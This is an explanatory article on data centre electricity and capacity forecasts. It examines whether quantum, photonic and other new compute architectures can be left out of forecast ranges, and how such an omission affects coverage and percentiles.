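# New Compute Architectures in Capacity Forecasts: Whether Quantum Computing and Similar Shifts Can Be Left Out

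## Capacity forecasts, their ranges and compute architectures

A capacity forecast projects how much computing hardware, or electric power for that hardware, will exist or be needed by a given year. Energy agencies, national laboratories, consultancies and research groups publish such forecasts for data centres. Many extend to 2030 and a few to 2050. They usually start from the equipment that operators buy today, which includes servers with general-purpose processors and, increasingly, servers with graphics processors (GPUs) and similar chips for artificial intelligence.

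A forecaster may assume today's kinds of chips and publish a low and a high figure for computing capacity in 2030 or 2050. Whether that range tells a reader anything about a world where much of the computing runs on something else, such as quantum computers, depends on how the forecaster produced the two figures and how much the new machines differ from the old ones. Explaining both factors requires some terms, starting with units, because forecasters do not all count the same thing.

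### What forecasters count

The most common quantity in capacity forecasts is electricity used over a year, in terawatt-hours (TWh); one TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that US data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity, and projects 649 TWh for 2030.

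People who build power lines and power plants need figures in gigawatts (GW) instead, because a line has to carry the load at every moment, not just on average. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, 649 TWh is an average draw of about 74 GW. Data centre operators, however, request far more grid capacity than they normally use, to allow for backup equipment and maintenance. Smith and colleagues assume that average use is half of what operators request, which doubles the figure to 148 GW, but they acknowledge that the evidence for this assumption is thin. Electricity use can also rise without a rise in requested capacity. In one of their scenarios, AI servers draw more power when idle and spend more of their time working, so electricity use rises to 782 TWh, but requested capacity stays at 148 GW because the machines and buildings are the same.

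Other forecasters count the hardware itself. Accelerators are chips that work beside the main processor and do large amounts of arithmetic in parallel. In the market data behind the Berkeley study, yearly accelerator shipments rise from just over 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030. Electricity use, however, depends on the installed base, which is all the machines running in a given year, whatever year they shipped. If accelerated servers last four years on average instead of five, the projected base of AI servers in 2030 falls from nearly 19 million to 16 million, and total electricity use falls from 649 to 590 TWh, even with the same purchases.

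Counting chips is also difficult because nobody knows the exact specifications of chips that will ship in 2030. Analysts at the International Data Corporation (IDC), who supply the shipment figures, therefore count future high-end GPUs in "B300-equivalents", or multiples of one existing Nvidia chip, based on the number and size of the pieces of silicon inside each chip. This standard chip is the forecast's functional unit. The choice of unit can change a forecast considerably, even if it covers only GPUs. Between successive editions of the data, IDC cut some estimates of 2030 shipments by as much as half while raising its revenue projections, and Smith and colleagues attribute part of the cut to a change in the functional unit.

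The last common unit is computing speed, measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is a calculation such as multiplying two numbers. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) project that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 will reach 2 × 10²² FLOP/s with two million chips and 9 GW of power. The leader in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, 200,000 chips and 0.3 GW. The projected machine is therefore a hundred times as fast, with ten times the chips and thirty times the power. Converting between FLOP/s and gigawatts in such forecasts requires a further forecast of how much computing future hardware will do per watt.

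Important decisions depend on these forecasts. *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Koomey, Schmidt and Das, 2025), a guide that Nvidia funded, explains that utilities use load forecasts to compare ways of meeting demand, often in formal resource plans. Utilities also have to commit early. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that a large AI data centre often arrives within 12 to 24 months, whereas new generation and transmission typically take three to seven years. The US Congress asked for the Berkeley series by law, and Pilz and colleagues wrote partly for policymakers who want to know which countries hold the most computing power.

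### Three ways to reach a number

The previous edition of the Berkeley study, *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), sorts the methods into bottom-up modelling, top-down modelling and extrapolation.

A bottom-up forecaster counts machines and multiplies. Take an invented server that draws 7 kilowatts (kW) at work and 2 kW when idle, and that works a fifth of the time. Its average draw is

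(7 kW × 0.2) + (2 kW × 0.8) = 3 kW.

Over 8,760 hours, a million of these servers use about 26 TWh, or 30 TWh if cooling and power losses add 14%. The Berkeley model does this calculation for each category of server, adds storage and networking equipment, and obtains the number of servers from shipments and lifetimes. A reader can see which assumption produces which part of the answer, but the model needs data that often do not exist, especially about the future. Smith and colleagues estimate that actual product orders extend six months to two years ahead, and beyond that the shipment figures are themselves forecasts.

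Top-down modellers start with measured totals and work back to the equipment. Shehabi and colleagues give the example of a 2014 study by Malmodin and co-workers, which took metered electricity use and data traffic from sites in Sweden, including seven large data and telecom centres, and used equipment statistics to scale them up to a world estimate. To project such an estimate forward, an analyst multiplies expected traffic by energy per unit of traffic. The meter readings are accurate, but they do not show what happens inside the building, so a change of technology is hard to detect. Mytton and Ashtine's review of 46 studies found only one that was purely top-down.

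Extrapolation needs only a starting value and a growth rate. Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers doubled about every 13 months between 2019 and 2025. Extending that pace from 300 MW in March 2025 to June 2030 gives a result close to their 9 GW. The method takes little effort and is transparent, but any error in the starting value or the rate compounds.

Actual forecasts often mix these methods or fit none of them neatly. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry, bases its scenarios on data centres that are operating, under construction or announced by developers. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, has an equipment-based model that runs to 2050, but no shipment data reach that far. Its *Annual Energy Outlook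 2026* (2026) assumes that the stock of AI servers grows exponentially until at least 2040, which is extrapolation inside a bottom-up model.

All of these methods depend on today's hardware, which enters the bottom-up model as watts per server, the top-down model as energy per unit of traffic, and the extrapolation as the slope of the line.

### Central figures, ranges and conditions

Smith and colleagues' 649 TWh is a reference case, meaning the forecaster's central projection, based on the data and assumptions the forecaster thinks best. Not every forecaster uses the label that way, so the middle line on a chart is not always a best guess. EIA has renamed its own "Reference case" the Counterfactual Baseline, an experimental control against which its other cases can be compared, and says that the baseline "should not be regarded as the most likely of the cases".

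Capacity forecasts usually give a scenario range around a central figure, spanning a low and a high projection. The Berkeley range for 2030 runs from 521 to 843 TWh, or 20% below the reference case to 30% above it. For the high end, Smith and colleagues set the uncertain inputs to their highest values together: 15% more custom AI chips, accelerators that last 5.5 years, AI servers that idle at 30% of their rated power instead of 20%, and busier machines throughout. They kept the number of GPUs at its reference value. For the low end they did the reverse. They call this a "stress test" and think it unlikely that all the inputs would reach their extremes together. That caveat is sensible, but no one has estimated the probability that the outcome will fall within the range.

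Comparing the ranges of several forecasters does not give a probability either. For 2030, EPRI gives roughly 380 to 790 TWh, and the International Energy Agency's figure from early 2025 was about 430 TWh. Xie and colleagues point out that such a spread reflects different assumptions and is not a statistical confidence interval. Forecasts sometimes also cover different quantities. EIA's *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026) gives 446 to 818 TWh for 2050, but this covers only servers, without their cooling. The Berkeley reference case implies about 425 TWh for servers alone by 2030, twenty years earlier.

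A prediction interval is a stronger claim than a range with no stated probability. It contains the outcome with a stated probability, such as 90%, which makes it possible to check the forecaster's record. If someone publishes many 90% intervals, about nine in ten should contain the true value, and the share that do is called their coverage. This check isn't possible with a single outcome and no stated probability.

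Prediction intervals are easy to confuse with confidence intervals. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing speed of leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.4 to 2.7. That interval describes uncertainty about the past growth rate. Compounded from March 2025 to June 2030, its two ends give speeds that differ by a factor of nearly two. A prediction interval for the leading machine of 2030 would have to be wider still, because individual machines scatter around the trend line and the growth rate may change.

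A conditional forecast holds only if a stated condition is met. Pilz and colleagues preface their 2030 figures with the words "if the observed trends continue". EIA's baseline assumes the laws of December 2025 and "evolutionary technological growth assumptions", and Smith and colleagues leave technological breakthroughs out of all their scenarios. A conditional forecast can also have a probability attached. For example, a forecaster could give a sound 90% interval on the condition that the kind of hardware does not change, but the interval would not tell readers how likely that condition is.

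### Compute architectures

Compute architecture means the basic way a machine computes. Engineers also use "architecture" more narrowly, for instance for the layout of a particular family of processors, but the broad sense is the useful one for forecasting.

The general-purpose processor, or CPU, runs most of the software on an ordinary computer. It has a modest number of powerful cores (the largest CPUs had 192 by 2025), and each core can run long sequences of varied instructions in which one step depends on the last. Conventional servers, whose only processors are CPUs, still make up about 60% of US servers in 2030 in the Berkeley reference case.

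A GPU has thousands of simple arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images, but they also suit neural networks very well, because running a neural network largely involves multiplying big tables of numbers. Custom AI chips, such as Google's Tensor Processing Unit, give up more flexibility to do this work more efficiently. These custom chips made up 27% of accelerator shipments in 2024 in the Berkeley data.

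Photonic and analog hardware does part of a calculation without representing numbers digitally. In a typical analog chip, a voltage stands for one number and the conductance of a memory cell for another. The current through the cell is their product, and currents that meet in a wire add up. Many photonic designs do something similar with the strength or phase of light. Both kinds of hardware could multiply using very little energy, but their precision is limited, and the converters between the analog part and the digital rest of the machine also use energy.

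A quantum computer works with qubits, physical systems that can be in a combination of the states 0 and 1. A quantum algorithm makes the possible results interfere, so that wrong answers tend to cancel and right ones become likely. This gives large advantages on certain problems, such as factoring big numbers and simulating molecules, but no known advantage on most everyday computing. Physical qubits make errors far too often for long calculations, so engineers combine many of them, perhaps hundreds or thousands, into one error-corrected logical qubit. The number of physical qubits in a machine is therefore a poor measure of what it can do.

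Most progress in computing takes place within an architecture. In leading AI supercomputers, Nvidia's V100 gave way to the A100 and then the H100, all of them GPUs. Pilz and colleagues found that computing per watt in these systems rose by a factor of 1.34 a year. Koomey and colleagues cite a doubling of computing efficiency every 2.6 years since 2000, or a factor of about 1.31 a year. Forecasters can extrapolate regular improvement like this. EIA does so in its High Electricity Demand case, where its modellers assume no gains in computing efficiency beyond the historical trend. For the baseline, they assume that, on top of that trend, the average power draw of servers falls by 10% every three years after 2040.

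An architecture break is a change in compute architecture large enough that relations fitted to the old hardware no longer predict demand. Koomey and colleagues treat electricity demand as the number of computations multiplied by the energy each one takes. A new architecture could lower demand by using far less energy per computation. It could also raise demand by making new tasks worth doing, which would multiply the number of computations.

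Under this definition, a new architecture does not count as a break just because it is new. The 2024 edition of the Berkeley study counted only GPUs among accelerators. For the update, Smith and colleagues added custom AI chips as a category with its own shipments and wattage, and the rest of the calculation worked as before. A photonic chip that did the same work in the same servers at 80% of the power could be added in the same way. The spread of GPU servers after 2016 is a better candidate for a break, though the distinction is a matter of degree. Scale also matters, since a handful of quantum computers in laboratories will not noticeably change a national total.

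An analyst can state next year's GPU in B300-equivalents or FLOP/s and be roughly right about how much capacity it adds, but a quantum computer's logical qubits have no such conversion. On a problem that suits it, a quantum computer might replace more conventional machines than anyone could build, while on an ordinary workload it might replace none. The forecaster would therefore have to know which problems people will use it for before counting it.

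## How new architectures drop out of a forecast

A bottom-up forecast adds up the electricity used by each kind of equipment on a list. A kind of machine missing from the list adds nothing to the central, low or high figures. The 2026 Berkeley study is a useful example because Smith and colleagues publish their equations and state what they leave out.

### From shipments to terawatt-hours

The calculation starts with IDC's figures for the number of servers shipped each year, which go back to 2003 and include forecasts to 2029. Smith and colleagues extend the growth rates by one year to reach 2030. Yearly shipments of all servers rise from 5.9 million in 2024 to 10.6 million in 2030. A second IDC dataset covers accelerators, which the modellers group into servers with two, four or eight GPUs, or with an average of five custom AI chips. That gives about 1.5 million accelerated servers shipped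 in 2024 and 4.4 million in 2030.

Shipments then become an installed base:

installed base this year = installed base last year + shipments this year − retirements this year

Retirements this year equal the shipments of *L* years ago, where *L* is the assumed lifetime. With a lifetime of five years, the accelerated servers running in 2030 are the ones that shipped from 2026 to 2030. With a lifetime of four years, the 2026 shipments are no longer counted, which is why the short-lifetime scenario has three million fewer machines. The equation retires servers only by age, so it doesn't account for an operator who might scrap a two-year-old GPU because something much better has come along.

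The next step is power. Manufacturers' specification sheets give a server's rated power, the most it could draw with every component at full load. At work, an AI server draws some fraction α of its rated power, and when idle it draws less. If it works for a share *T* of the year, its average draw is

P(average) = T × α × P(rated) + (1 − T) × P(idle)

For AI servers, Smith and colleagues set idle power at 20% of rated power, based on measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory. They set *T* at 80% for servers that train AI models. For servers that do inference, which means running a trained model to answer users' requests, *T* reaches only 20% by 2030, because operators need enough machines for the busiest hours and many of them are idle the rest of the time. Training takes about 35% of AI server power in 2024 and about 20% in 2030, so the lower inference value applies to a growing share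 of that power.

Finally, the modellers multiply average power by the number of machines and the 8,760 hours in a year, then add up the results for all equipment categories. They multiply this total by the power usage effectiveness (PUE) to account for cooling and power losses. PUE is the electricity used by the whole building divided by the electricity used by its computing equipment. The US average falls from 1.45 in 2024 to 1.36 in 2030.

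Applying the study's shares to the reference case of 649 TWh gives roughly 357 TWh for AI servers, 68 TWh for conventional servers and 52 TWh for storage and networking. The remaining 172 TWh, approximately, goes to cooling and losses.

A forecaster would need the yearly shipments, lifetime, rated power, idle power, utilization and cooling overhead of quantum computers to add them to this sum. Without those numbers, the sum still gives a total, but it covers only the other categories. Readers can't tell from the total that a category is missing, because including a category with no machines in it would give the same result.

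### Where the Berkeley range comes from

Smith and colleagues ran four sensitivity scenarios around the reference case, each changing one part of the calculation. They then combined the extreme values into a low and a high bound.

| Scenario | Change from the reference case | 2030 electricity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case | None | 649 TWh | – |
| Consolidated Deployment | 15% fewer GPUs and custom AI chips | 578 TWh | −10.8% |
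| High ASIC | 15% more custom AI chips | 664 TWh | +2.4% |
| Low Accelerator Lifetime | Four years instead of five | 590 TWh | −9.1% |
| High Inference Energy | AI servers draw 30% of rated power when idle instead of 20%; inference servers work 30% of the time instead of 20% | 782 TWh | +20.6% |
| Compounded range, low | All the lowest values together | 521 TWh | −19.6% |
| Compounded range, high | All the highest values together | 843 TWh | +29.9% |

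The High Inference Energy scenario moves the total most, and a small example shows why. Take again the invented server that draws 7 kW at work and 2 kW when idle, and that works a fifth of the time, for an average of 3 kW. If it idles at 3 kW and works 30% of the time, its average is

(7 kW × 0.3) + (3 kW × 0.7) = 4.2 kW.

The same machine therefore draws 40% more electricity. The draw of training servers changes much less because the scenario leaves them working 80% of the time, so the average draw of all AI servers rises by about 28%.

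Each of these scenarios came from a disagreement about equipment that people already make or use. Smith and colleagues lowered the shipments because IDC had repeatedly cut its own unit forecasts, and because some of the custom chips in the US count may be installed abroad (Google sells time on its chips in the Netherlands and Taiwan). They raised the number of custom chips because Omdia, a rival research firm, counts many more than IDC does. They shortened the lifetime because of reports that some GPUs last only one to three years, although Google says its eight-year-old chips are still in full use. Industry experts suggested that idle power in commercial AI data centres could be as high as 50% of rated power, while a hardware architect at a large chip maker confirmed the original 20%, and the modellers tested 30%.

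The modellers include an uncertainty in the range when two data sources conflict or when someone in the industry gives a reason to change a number. They remove it when neither condition applies. The 2024 edition varied the cooling overhead and the power that AI servers draw in operation. The update varies neither, because the modellers now have measurements or simulations they trust and nobody told them to change the values.

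All six inputs behind the compounded range describe GPUs and custom AI chips: the number of each, how long they last, how much power they draw when idle, and how busy they are in training and in inference. The number of conventional servers stays at 29.6 million throughout, and the storage, networking and cooling assumptions don't change either. The 322 TWh gap between the low and high figures therefore reflects uncertainty about today's AI servers and the plans to buy more of them. Most of the uncertainty about 2030 may well be of this kind. But a new architecture could hardly be included, because a scenario needs a number that someone can dispute, and there isn't one yet for a machine with no sales.

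### The stated exclusion and its reason

Smith and colleagues say that all their scenarios represent current trends, technologies and practices. They do not model large departures from the current path, whether from technological breakthroughs, market shifts, supply chains, regulation or a shortage of grid power. They acknowledge that such changes could matter, but say that quantifying them "would require speculation that goes beyond available data".

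This is a fair reason, though the line between data and speculation is less sharp than it sounds. Orders for accelerators reach two years ahead at most, so nobody has data on the chips of 2030 either. For GPUs, the modellers use a market analyst's projection, which is a guess based on a long run of sales. A projection for quantum computers would also be a guess, but much weaker evidence because there have been almost no sales to base it on.

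The sentence also groups together possible changes that differ widely in how much evidence there is about them. Analysts have evidence about a possible shortage of grid power, such as waiting times for connections and transformers, and other forecasters have built scenarios around it. There is no comparable record for a breakthrough in computing hardware.

Shehabi and colleagues had already put transitions in the "technological base" outside the scope of their study in the 2024 edition. They were also more specific about the obstacle, writing that emerging technologies are hard to include in scenarios without credible data on technical, energy and economic performance. They called for public datasets on how ready each technology is for adoption, how much energy it needs and what it costs. On this view, better data could partly close the gap. That seems right for a photonic chip with a working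 prototype and a price, but less plausible for a machine whose uses are still unknown, because the missing data would include what people will want to do with it.

The exclusion appears in the overview chapter. The executive summary before it gives the range of 521 to 843 TWh, or 9.5% to 15.3% of US electricity, without mentioning breakthroughs, so anyone who quotes the summary will quote the range without its condition.

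### An exclusion inside the unit

Even without that sentence, the study would exclude new architectures because of how it counts future chips. It measures a future GPU in B300-equivalents by its dies, the pieces of silicon inside the chip.

Chip makers can currently sell as many advanced dies as the factories can produce, so the supply of dies limits the market. Future GPUs will contain more or larger dies, but analysts expect total die production to stay in line with current estimates, whatever products the dies end up in. Power consumption also scales with die size. A forecaster can therefore count a future GPU with twice the silicon of a B300 as two B300s, drawing about twice the power, without knowing its name, price or speed.

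Smith and colleagues model all future advanced GPUs as B300-equivalents, even though Nvidia has already published specifications for its next generation, Rubin. As a result, the rated power of a four-GPU server stays constant after 2026 in their model.

Converting chips by silicon area works well for ordinary progress. If a 2029 GPU does three times as many calculations with the same area of silicon, the electricity forecast does not need to change, because the unit is based on silicon area, not calculations. The method is inaccurate for a chip whose power use does not follow its area. An analog chip might be as large as a B300 and draw a tenth of the power, but it would be counted as a full B300, overstating its power use tenfold. A forecaster could give the analog chip its own category and wattage, as the Berkeley modellers did for custom AI chips. But the shipment forecast would also have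 to change, because it is based on the assumption that the supply of GPU dies limits how much computing operators can install. That limit would no longer hold if another kind of machine could do the same work without those dies.

Die area can't be used to estimate how much electricity a whole quantum computing installation uses, whether its qubits sit on a chip or are single atoms held in a vacuum. The B300-equivalent is a good unit when compute comes from GPUs, but a forecaster who adopts it has assumed that compute will come from GPUs before choosing any scenarios.

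### Bitcoin mining and the limits of shipment data

A forecast can also leave out hardware that already exists in large numbers. Bitcoin miners earn new coins by computing hashes, fixed-length codes derived from transaction data, until one meets a condition that the network sets. They use specialised chips that do only this calculation and run at full power day and night. Shehabi and colleagues wanted to include mining in their 2024 study, but their shipment data did not cover these chips, and mining companies publish little about their sites. They therefore could not use the bottom-up method they had used for every other kind of equipment.

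They switched to a top-down method. Analysts can use public data to estimate the rate at which the world's miners compute hashes. A research group at Cambridge estimates the energy needed per hash from the specifications of more than 100 chip models. Multiplying the two gives the world's electricity use for mining, and the locations of participating miners suggest that the US share has been about 35% since China banned mining in 2021.

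Shehabi and colleagues report an independent check by EIA, which identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States and found the power capacity of 101 of them, a total of 10,275 megawatts. If these sites ran at 80% of capacity, they used about 70 TWh in 2023. All other US data centres used 176 TWh that year. The data behind the 176 TWh figure left out the mining machines, which on this estimate used about two-fifths as much electricity as all the data centres included.

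The projection also needed a different driver. The modellers project shipments for servers. For mining, they fitted a line between the price of Bitcoin and electricity use, and found that a price rise of $1,000 went with an extra 0.058 TWh a month. They then used scenarios in which the price doubled or rose fivefold by 2028. One unfamiliar kind of chip therefore required a new dataset, a new method and a new explanation of demand. The main total in 2024 excluded cryptocurrency, and the 2026 update also leaves it out of scope.

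Custom AI chips are partly hidden for reasons similar to those for mining chips, which are an extreme case. Their manufacturers report revenue from custom chips as a single sum, and the companies that design and use them rarely disclose how many they have installed. IDC estimates only a world total, and Smith and colleagues use that total for the United States because they have no data for scaling it down. GPU servers were also once a minor item, and the scenarios in Berkeley's 2016 report did not include their rise.

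Bitcoin was also a lucky case because outsiders can estimate the network's total output. If a few companies ran quantum computers for their own research or rented them out by the hour, outsiders would probably have no such public measure.

### How other forecasters handle new hardware

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, takes its method from the Berkeley model. IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) starts from server shipments and projects that the world's data centres will use 945 TWh in 2030, up from about 415 TWh in 2024. Despite the shared method, IEA's figure for the United States in 2030, about 430 TWh, is well below the Berkeley range from the following year. Smith and colleagues take the gap as a sign of how much the results depend on the shipment assumptions. Both forecasts concern the same family of chips, so a competent rival estimate can fall outside a forecast's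 range even when no one has assumed a break.

The IEA's central projection for 2035, the Base Case, is around 1,200 TWh of electricity use. In the Lift-Off Case, people adopt AI faster and electricity use exceeds 1,700 TWh. In the Headwinds Case, weak profits and slow grid connections limit it to about 700 TWh. In the High Efficiency Case, demand for digital services is the same as in the Base Case, but better software, cooling and chips reduce electricity use to about 970 TWh.

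Different hardware could enter the forecast through the High Efficiency Case. There, IEA assumes that operators use more custom chips and more field-programmable gate arrays, whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure. Both are digital chips already on the market, but a photonic or analog chip that did the same work with less power would fit easily into the case as a further reduction in energy per task.

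This case cannot include a chip that makes people want more computing. It assumes the same demand for computing as the Base Case, so new hardware can only reduce electricity use. But IEA writes in the same report that accelerated servers, though much more efficient per task than conventional ones, also "unlocked many new tasks", and that demand grew faster than efficiency. World data centre electricity use grew by 3% a year from 2005 to 2015 and by 10% a year from 2015 to 2024. A forecaster in 2015 who treated the GPU purely as an efficiency gain would have lowered the forecast when it should have been raised.

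The IEA discusses quantum computing in a separate passage on the future of computing, where a table rates 16 technologies and approaches from one to four dots. Quantum computing gets one dot for adoption both today and in 2030, but three for its potential to save energy. Photonic circuits also get three for potential savings, and their adoption rating rises from one dot today to two in 2030. Neuromorphic chips, which imitate the structure of the brain, have the same adoption ratings as photonic circuits but get four dots for potential savings. The ratings leave out rebound, the extra use that follows when computing gets cheaper.

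The dots show that IEA's analysts considered new architectures and expected little adoption by 2030, which is more than most forecasts offer. But the table does not give the number of terawatt-hours each dot represents, and its ratings end in 2030 while the cases run to 2035, so a reader cannot use it to widen or narrow the forecast range.

A year later, IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) kept the same four cases and barely changed the central projection, which is now 950 TWh in 2030. In the executive summary, IEA traces AI's energy demand to three uncertain trends: efficiency, the spread of AI use, and new AI abilities that lead to more energy-hungry uses. IEA adds that demand after 2030 could exceed its earlier cases if manufacturers overcome their bottlenecks and the energy-hungry uses catch on. Neither the summary nor IEA's overview web page, *Artificial intelligence*, mentions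 new compute architectures. According to the web page, the cases differ in the speed of AI adoption, the speed of efficiency improvements and bottlenecks in the energy sector.

The analysts may have left out quantum computers because they judged that the machines will not matter by 2035, or they may not have considered the question. Efficiency is also a broad enough category to include a lot of change. According to the IEA, software and hardware improvements have recently cut the energy per AI task by at least a factor of ten each year, yet data centre electricity use still grew by 17% in 2025. A chip that halved the energy per task would be a small improvement by comparison.

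EPRI instead starts from data centre sites, and the power that a developer requests for a site does not specify which machines will fill it. A new architecture could in principle be installed there without changing the forecast. But developers who plan sites today size them for GPUs, so the forecast still depends on expectations about current hardware, which are harder to see in developers' plans than in a table of wattages.

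EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* has the longest horizon, running to 2050. If servers last about five years, operators will have replaced their machines nearly five times by then. The baseline relies on "evolutionary technological growth assumptions", which exclude abrupt changes in technology without naming any. It does allow for better hardware through extra reductions in server power after 2040, which reach about 30% by 2050. This allowance could stand in for hardware that nobody can name yet, but only if that hardware arrives gradually after 2040 and lowers demand.

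Pilz and colleagues' supercomputer forecast assumes that observed trends continue. This means it assumes that nothing will disrupt those trends, including a shift to a new computing architecture.

| Forecast | Furthest year | New architectures | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shehabi and colleagues, 2024 | 2028 | Excluded openly | Transitions in the "technological base" are out of scope |
| Smith and colleagues, 2026 | 2030 | Excluded openly | No technological breakthroughs in any scenario |
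| Pilz and colleagues, 2025 | 2030 | Excluded by a general condition | Observed trends must continue |
| EPRI, 2026 | 2030 | Left open by the method | Starts from existing and announced sites, whatever machines they hold |
| IEA, 2025 | 2035 | Partly covered by efficiency | High Efficiency Case; separate ratings for quantum, photonic and neuromorphic computing |
| IEA, 2026 | 2035 | Unmentioned in the executive summary | Same four cases, including High Efficiency |
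| EIA, 2026 | 2050 | Excluded by assumption, partly covered by efficiency | "Evolutionary" technology; extra fall in server power after 2040 |

The exclusions are clearest in the two forecasts with short horizons, where the omission probably matters least. EIA looks 20 years further ahead than Smith and colleagues, but readers have to infer its position from an adjective and an efficiency rate. Ideally, the exclusions would be clearest in the longer-range forecasts.

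### Which units can register a quantum computer

Given the data, some of these forecasts could include a new architecture and others could not, depending mostly on what they count.

New architectures fit most easily into a forecast measured in electricity. A quantum computer needs power for its control electronics and, in many designs, for refrigerators or lasers, and a meter records that power whatever the machine computes. The Berkeley equations could include quantum computers as one more category, given the number of machines and the wattage of each. A thousand hypothetical machines, each drawing one megawatt around the clock, would use 8.8 TWh a year, or 1.3% of the reference case for 2030.

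Such an entry would cover only the new machine's own consumption. It would not show how many fewer GPUs an operator needs, or how many more conventional servers it needs to process the new results. The forecaster has to decide separately how one kind of hardware affects the others, and the two Berkeley editions show how arbitrary that decision can be. In 2024 the modellers kept the total number of servers fixed, so removing a GPU server from the forecast added a conventional one. In 2026 they assumed no replacement at all, so changing the number of accelerated servers no longer affects the number of conventional ones. The actual replacement ratio between GPUs and CPUs is probably somewhere between zero and one for one, while the ratio between quantum computers and GPUs depends entirely on the problem.

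A forecast could also use dollars as its unit. IDC's analysts estimate revenue from accelerator sales first, then convert it into a number of chips using an average price. A forecast in dollars could include sales of quantum computers. But converting dollars to watts relies on the prices and wattages of familiar chips, so an unfamiliar chip would need its own price and wattage.

A quantum computer's capacity can't be expressed in B300-equivalents or FLOP/s, so the only consistent choice is to leave it out of a forecast in those units. If quantum computers had taken over a large share of the world's chemical simulation by 2030, Pilz and colleagues' projection of 2 × 10²² FLOP/s for the leading AI supercomputer could still turn out exactly right. A forecast in gigawatts could turn out wrong, which would give people a reason to ask what it had left out.

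## What the omission does to a stated range

A forecaster who leaves out new hardware can still give a sound range for demand if no such hardware arrives. Most readers, though, want a range that covers both cases. How much the two ranges differ depends on how likely a shift to new hardware is and what demand would be after it.

### Coverage when a break is possible

Suppose a forecaster publishes a 90% prediction interval for electricity use in 2030, on the condition that no break occurs. Electricity use can land inside the interval without a break, or it can land there despite one. These cases can't both happen, so their probabilities add up, which is the law of total probability:

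P(in range) = (1 − *b*) × *c*₀ + *b* × *c*₁

Here *b* is the chance of a break by 2030, *c*₀ is the coverage without a break, and *c*₁ is the coverage with one. The forecaster has stated only *c*₀, which is 0.9.

The worst case for the interval is a break so large that demand always falls outside it, which makes *c*₁ zero. Coverage is then 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5% if the chance of a break is 5%, and 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% if the chance is 20%. These break probabilities are illustrations, not estimates.

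A milder break lowers coverage less. If half of the break outcomes still fall inside the interval, a 5% chance of a break lowers coverage only to 88%. Those outcomes could fall inside if energy savings and extra use cancelled out.

The loss of 4.5 percentage points raises the chance of a miss from 10% to 14.5%, a 45% increase. For a 99% interval, the same 5% chance of a break raises the chance of a miss from 1% to almost 6%. The proportional increase is larger when the forecaster states a higher confidence level.

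### The centre and the edges

A small chance of a break barely moves the central figure. Take the 649 TWh of the Berkeley reference case as if it were the mean of all no-break outcomes (which Smith and colleagues don't claim), and suppose that a break would halve demand. With a 5% chance of a break, the mean becomes

(0.95 × 649) + (0.05 × 324.5) ≈ 633 TWh.

The drop of 16 TWh is about as large as the increase in the study's High ASIC scenario, the mildest of its four variations.

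Breaks in opposite directions can even cancel out in the mean, so checking only the mean can hide their effect. With a 4% chance that demand halves and a 2% chance that it doubles, the mean stays at 649 TWh, but there is a 6% chance of an outcome around 325 or 1,298 TWh, both far outside the Berkeley range of 521 to 843 TWh.

The edges of an interval are more sensitive to the omission. The lower edge of a 90% interval is usually the 5th percentile, the value that demand has a 5% chance of falling below. Suppose a break has a 2% chance of happening and would put demand below every no-break outcome. The break then accounts for two of the five percentage points, and no-break outcomes account for the other three. Those outcomes have a total probability of 98%, so the true 5th percentile is the 3.06th percentile of the no-break forecast (0.03 / 0.98 = 3.06%).

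If the chance of a break is 5%, break outcomes make up the entire bottom 5% of the distribution, so the true 5th percentile lies at or below the bottom of the no-break distribution. If the chance is higher, the lower edge of the range depends entirely on how far demand would fall after a break, which is probably what the forecaster knows least about.

| Chance of a break that halves demand | Coverage of a 90% interval | Mean | True 5th percentile |
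|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 649 TWh | 5th percentile of the no-break forecast |
| 1% | 89.1% | 646 TWh | 4.04th percentile of the no-break forecast |
| 2% | 88.2% | 643 TWh | 3.06th percentile of the no-break forecast |
| 5% | 85.5% | 633 TWh | At or below the bottom of the no-break forecast |
| 20% | 72% | 584 TWh | Among the break outcomes |

The table assumes that every break outcome lies below every no-break outcome, so the upper edge of the range hardly moves. With a 5% chance of a break, the true 95th percentile is the 94.7th percentile of the no-break forecast. If a break raised demand instead, the upper edge would move and the lower edge hardly would.

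How much this matters depends on the decision. A utility estimating its average fuel purchases can tolerate a mean that is off by 2.5%. An investor checking whether a power plant would still pay for itself if demand fell short of expectations needs the lower edge of the range, and a small chance of a break can move that edge a lot.

### Ranges without probabilities

Nobody has given the Berkeley range a value of *c*₀, so the coverage formula can give only the proportional loss, not the resulting coverage. A 5% chance of a break outside the range cuts its coverage by a twentieth, whatever that coverage is. For example, 60% would fall to 57%, and 95% to about 90%.

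Outcomes can also fall outside a scenario range without any shift in computing. EIA's *AEO Retrospective 2025* (2026) compares the agency's old projections with actual outcomes. In some years, US natural gas production exceeded even the High Oil and Gas Supply case, in which EIA had assumed faster resource development than in its central case. EIA attributes the growth in production to more efficient shale gas extraction and foreign demand.

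Data centre forecasts can also change quickly while the hardware stays much the same. EPRI reports in a press release, *Data Centers Could Consume Up to 17% of U.S. Electricity by 2030* (2026), that its new estimates of data centre load are 60% higher than its 2024 estimates. It attributes the increase to 18 months of faster construction and planning. Compared with a revision of that size, losing a few points of coverage to a possible break is a minor problem, at least for 2030.

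### The case for a conditional forecast

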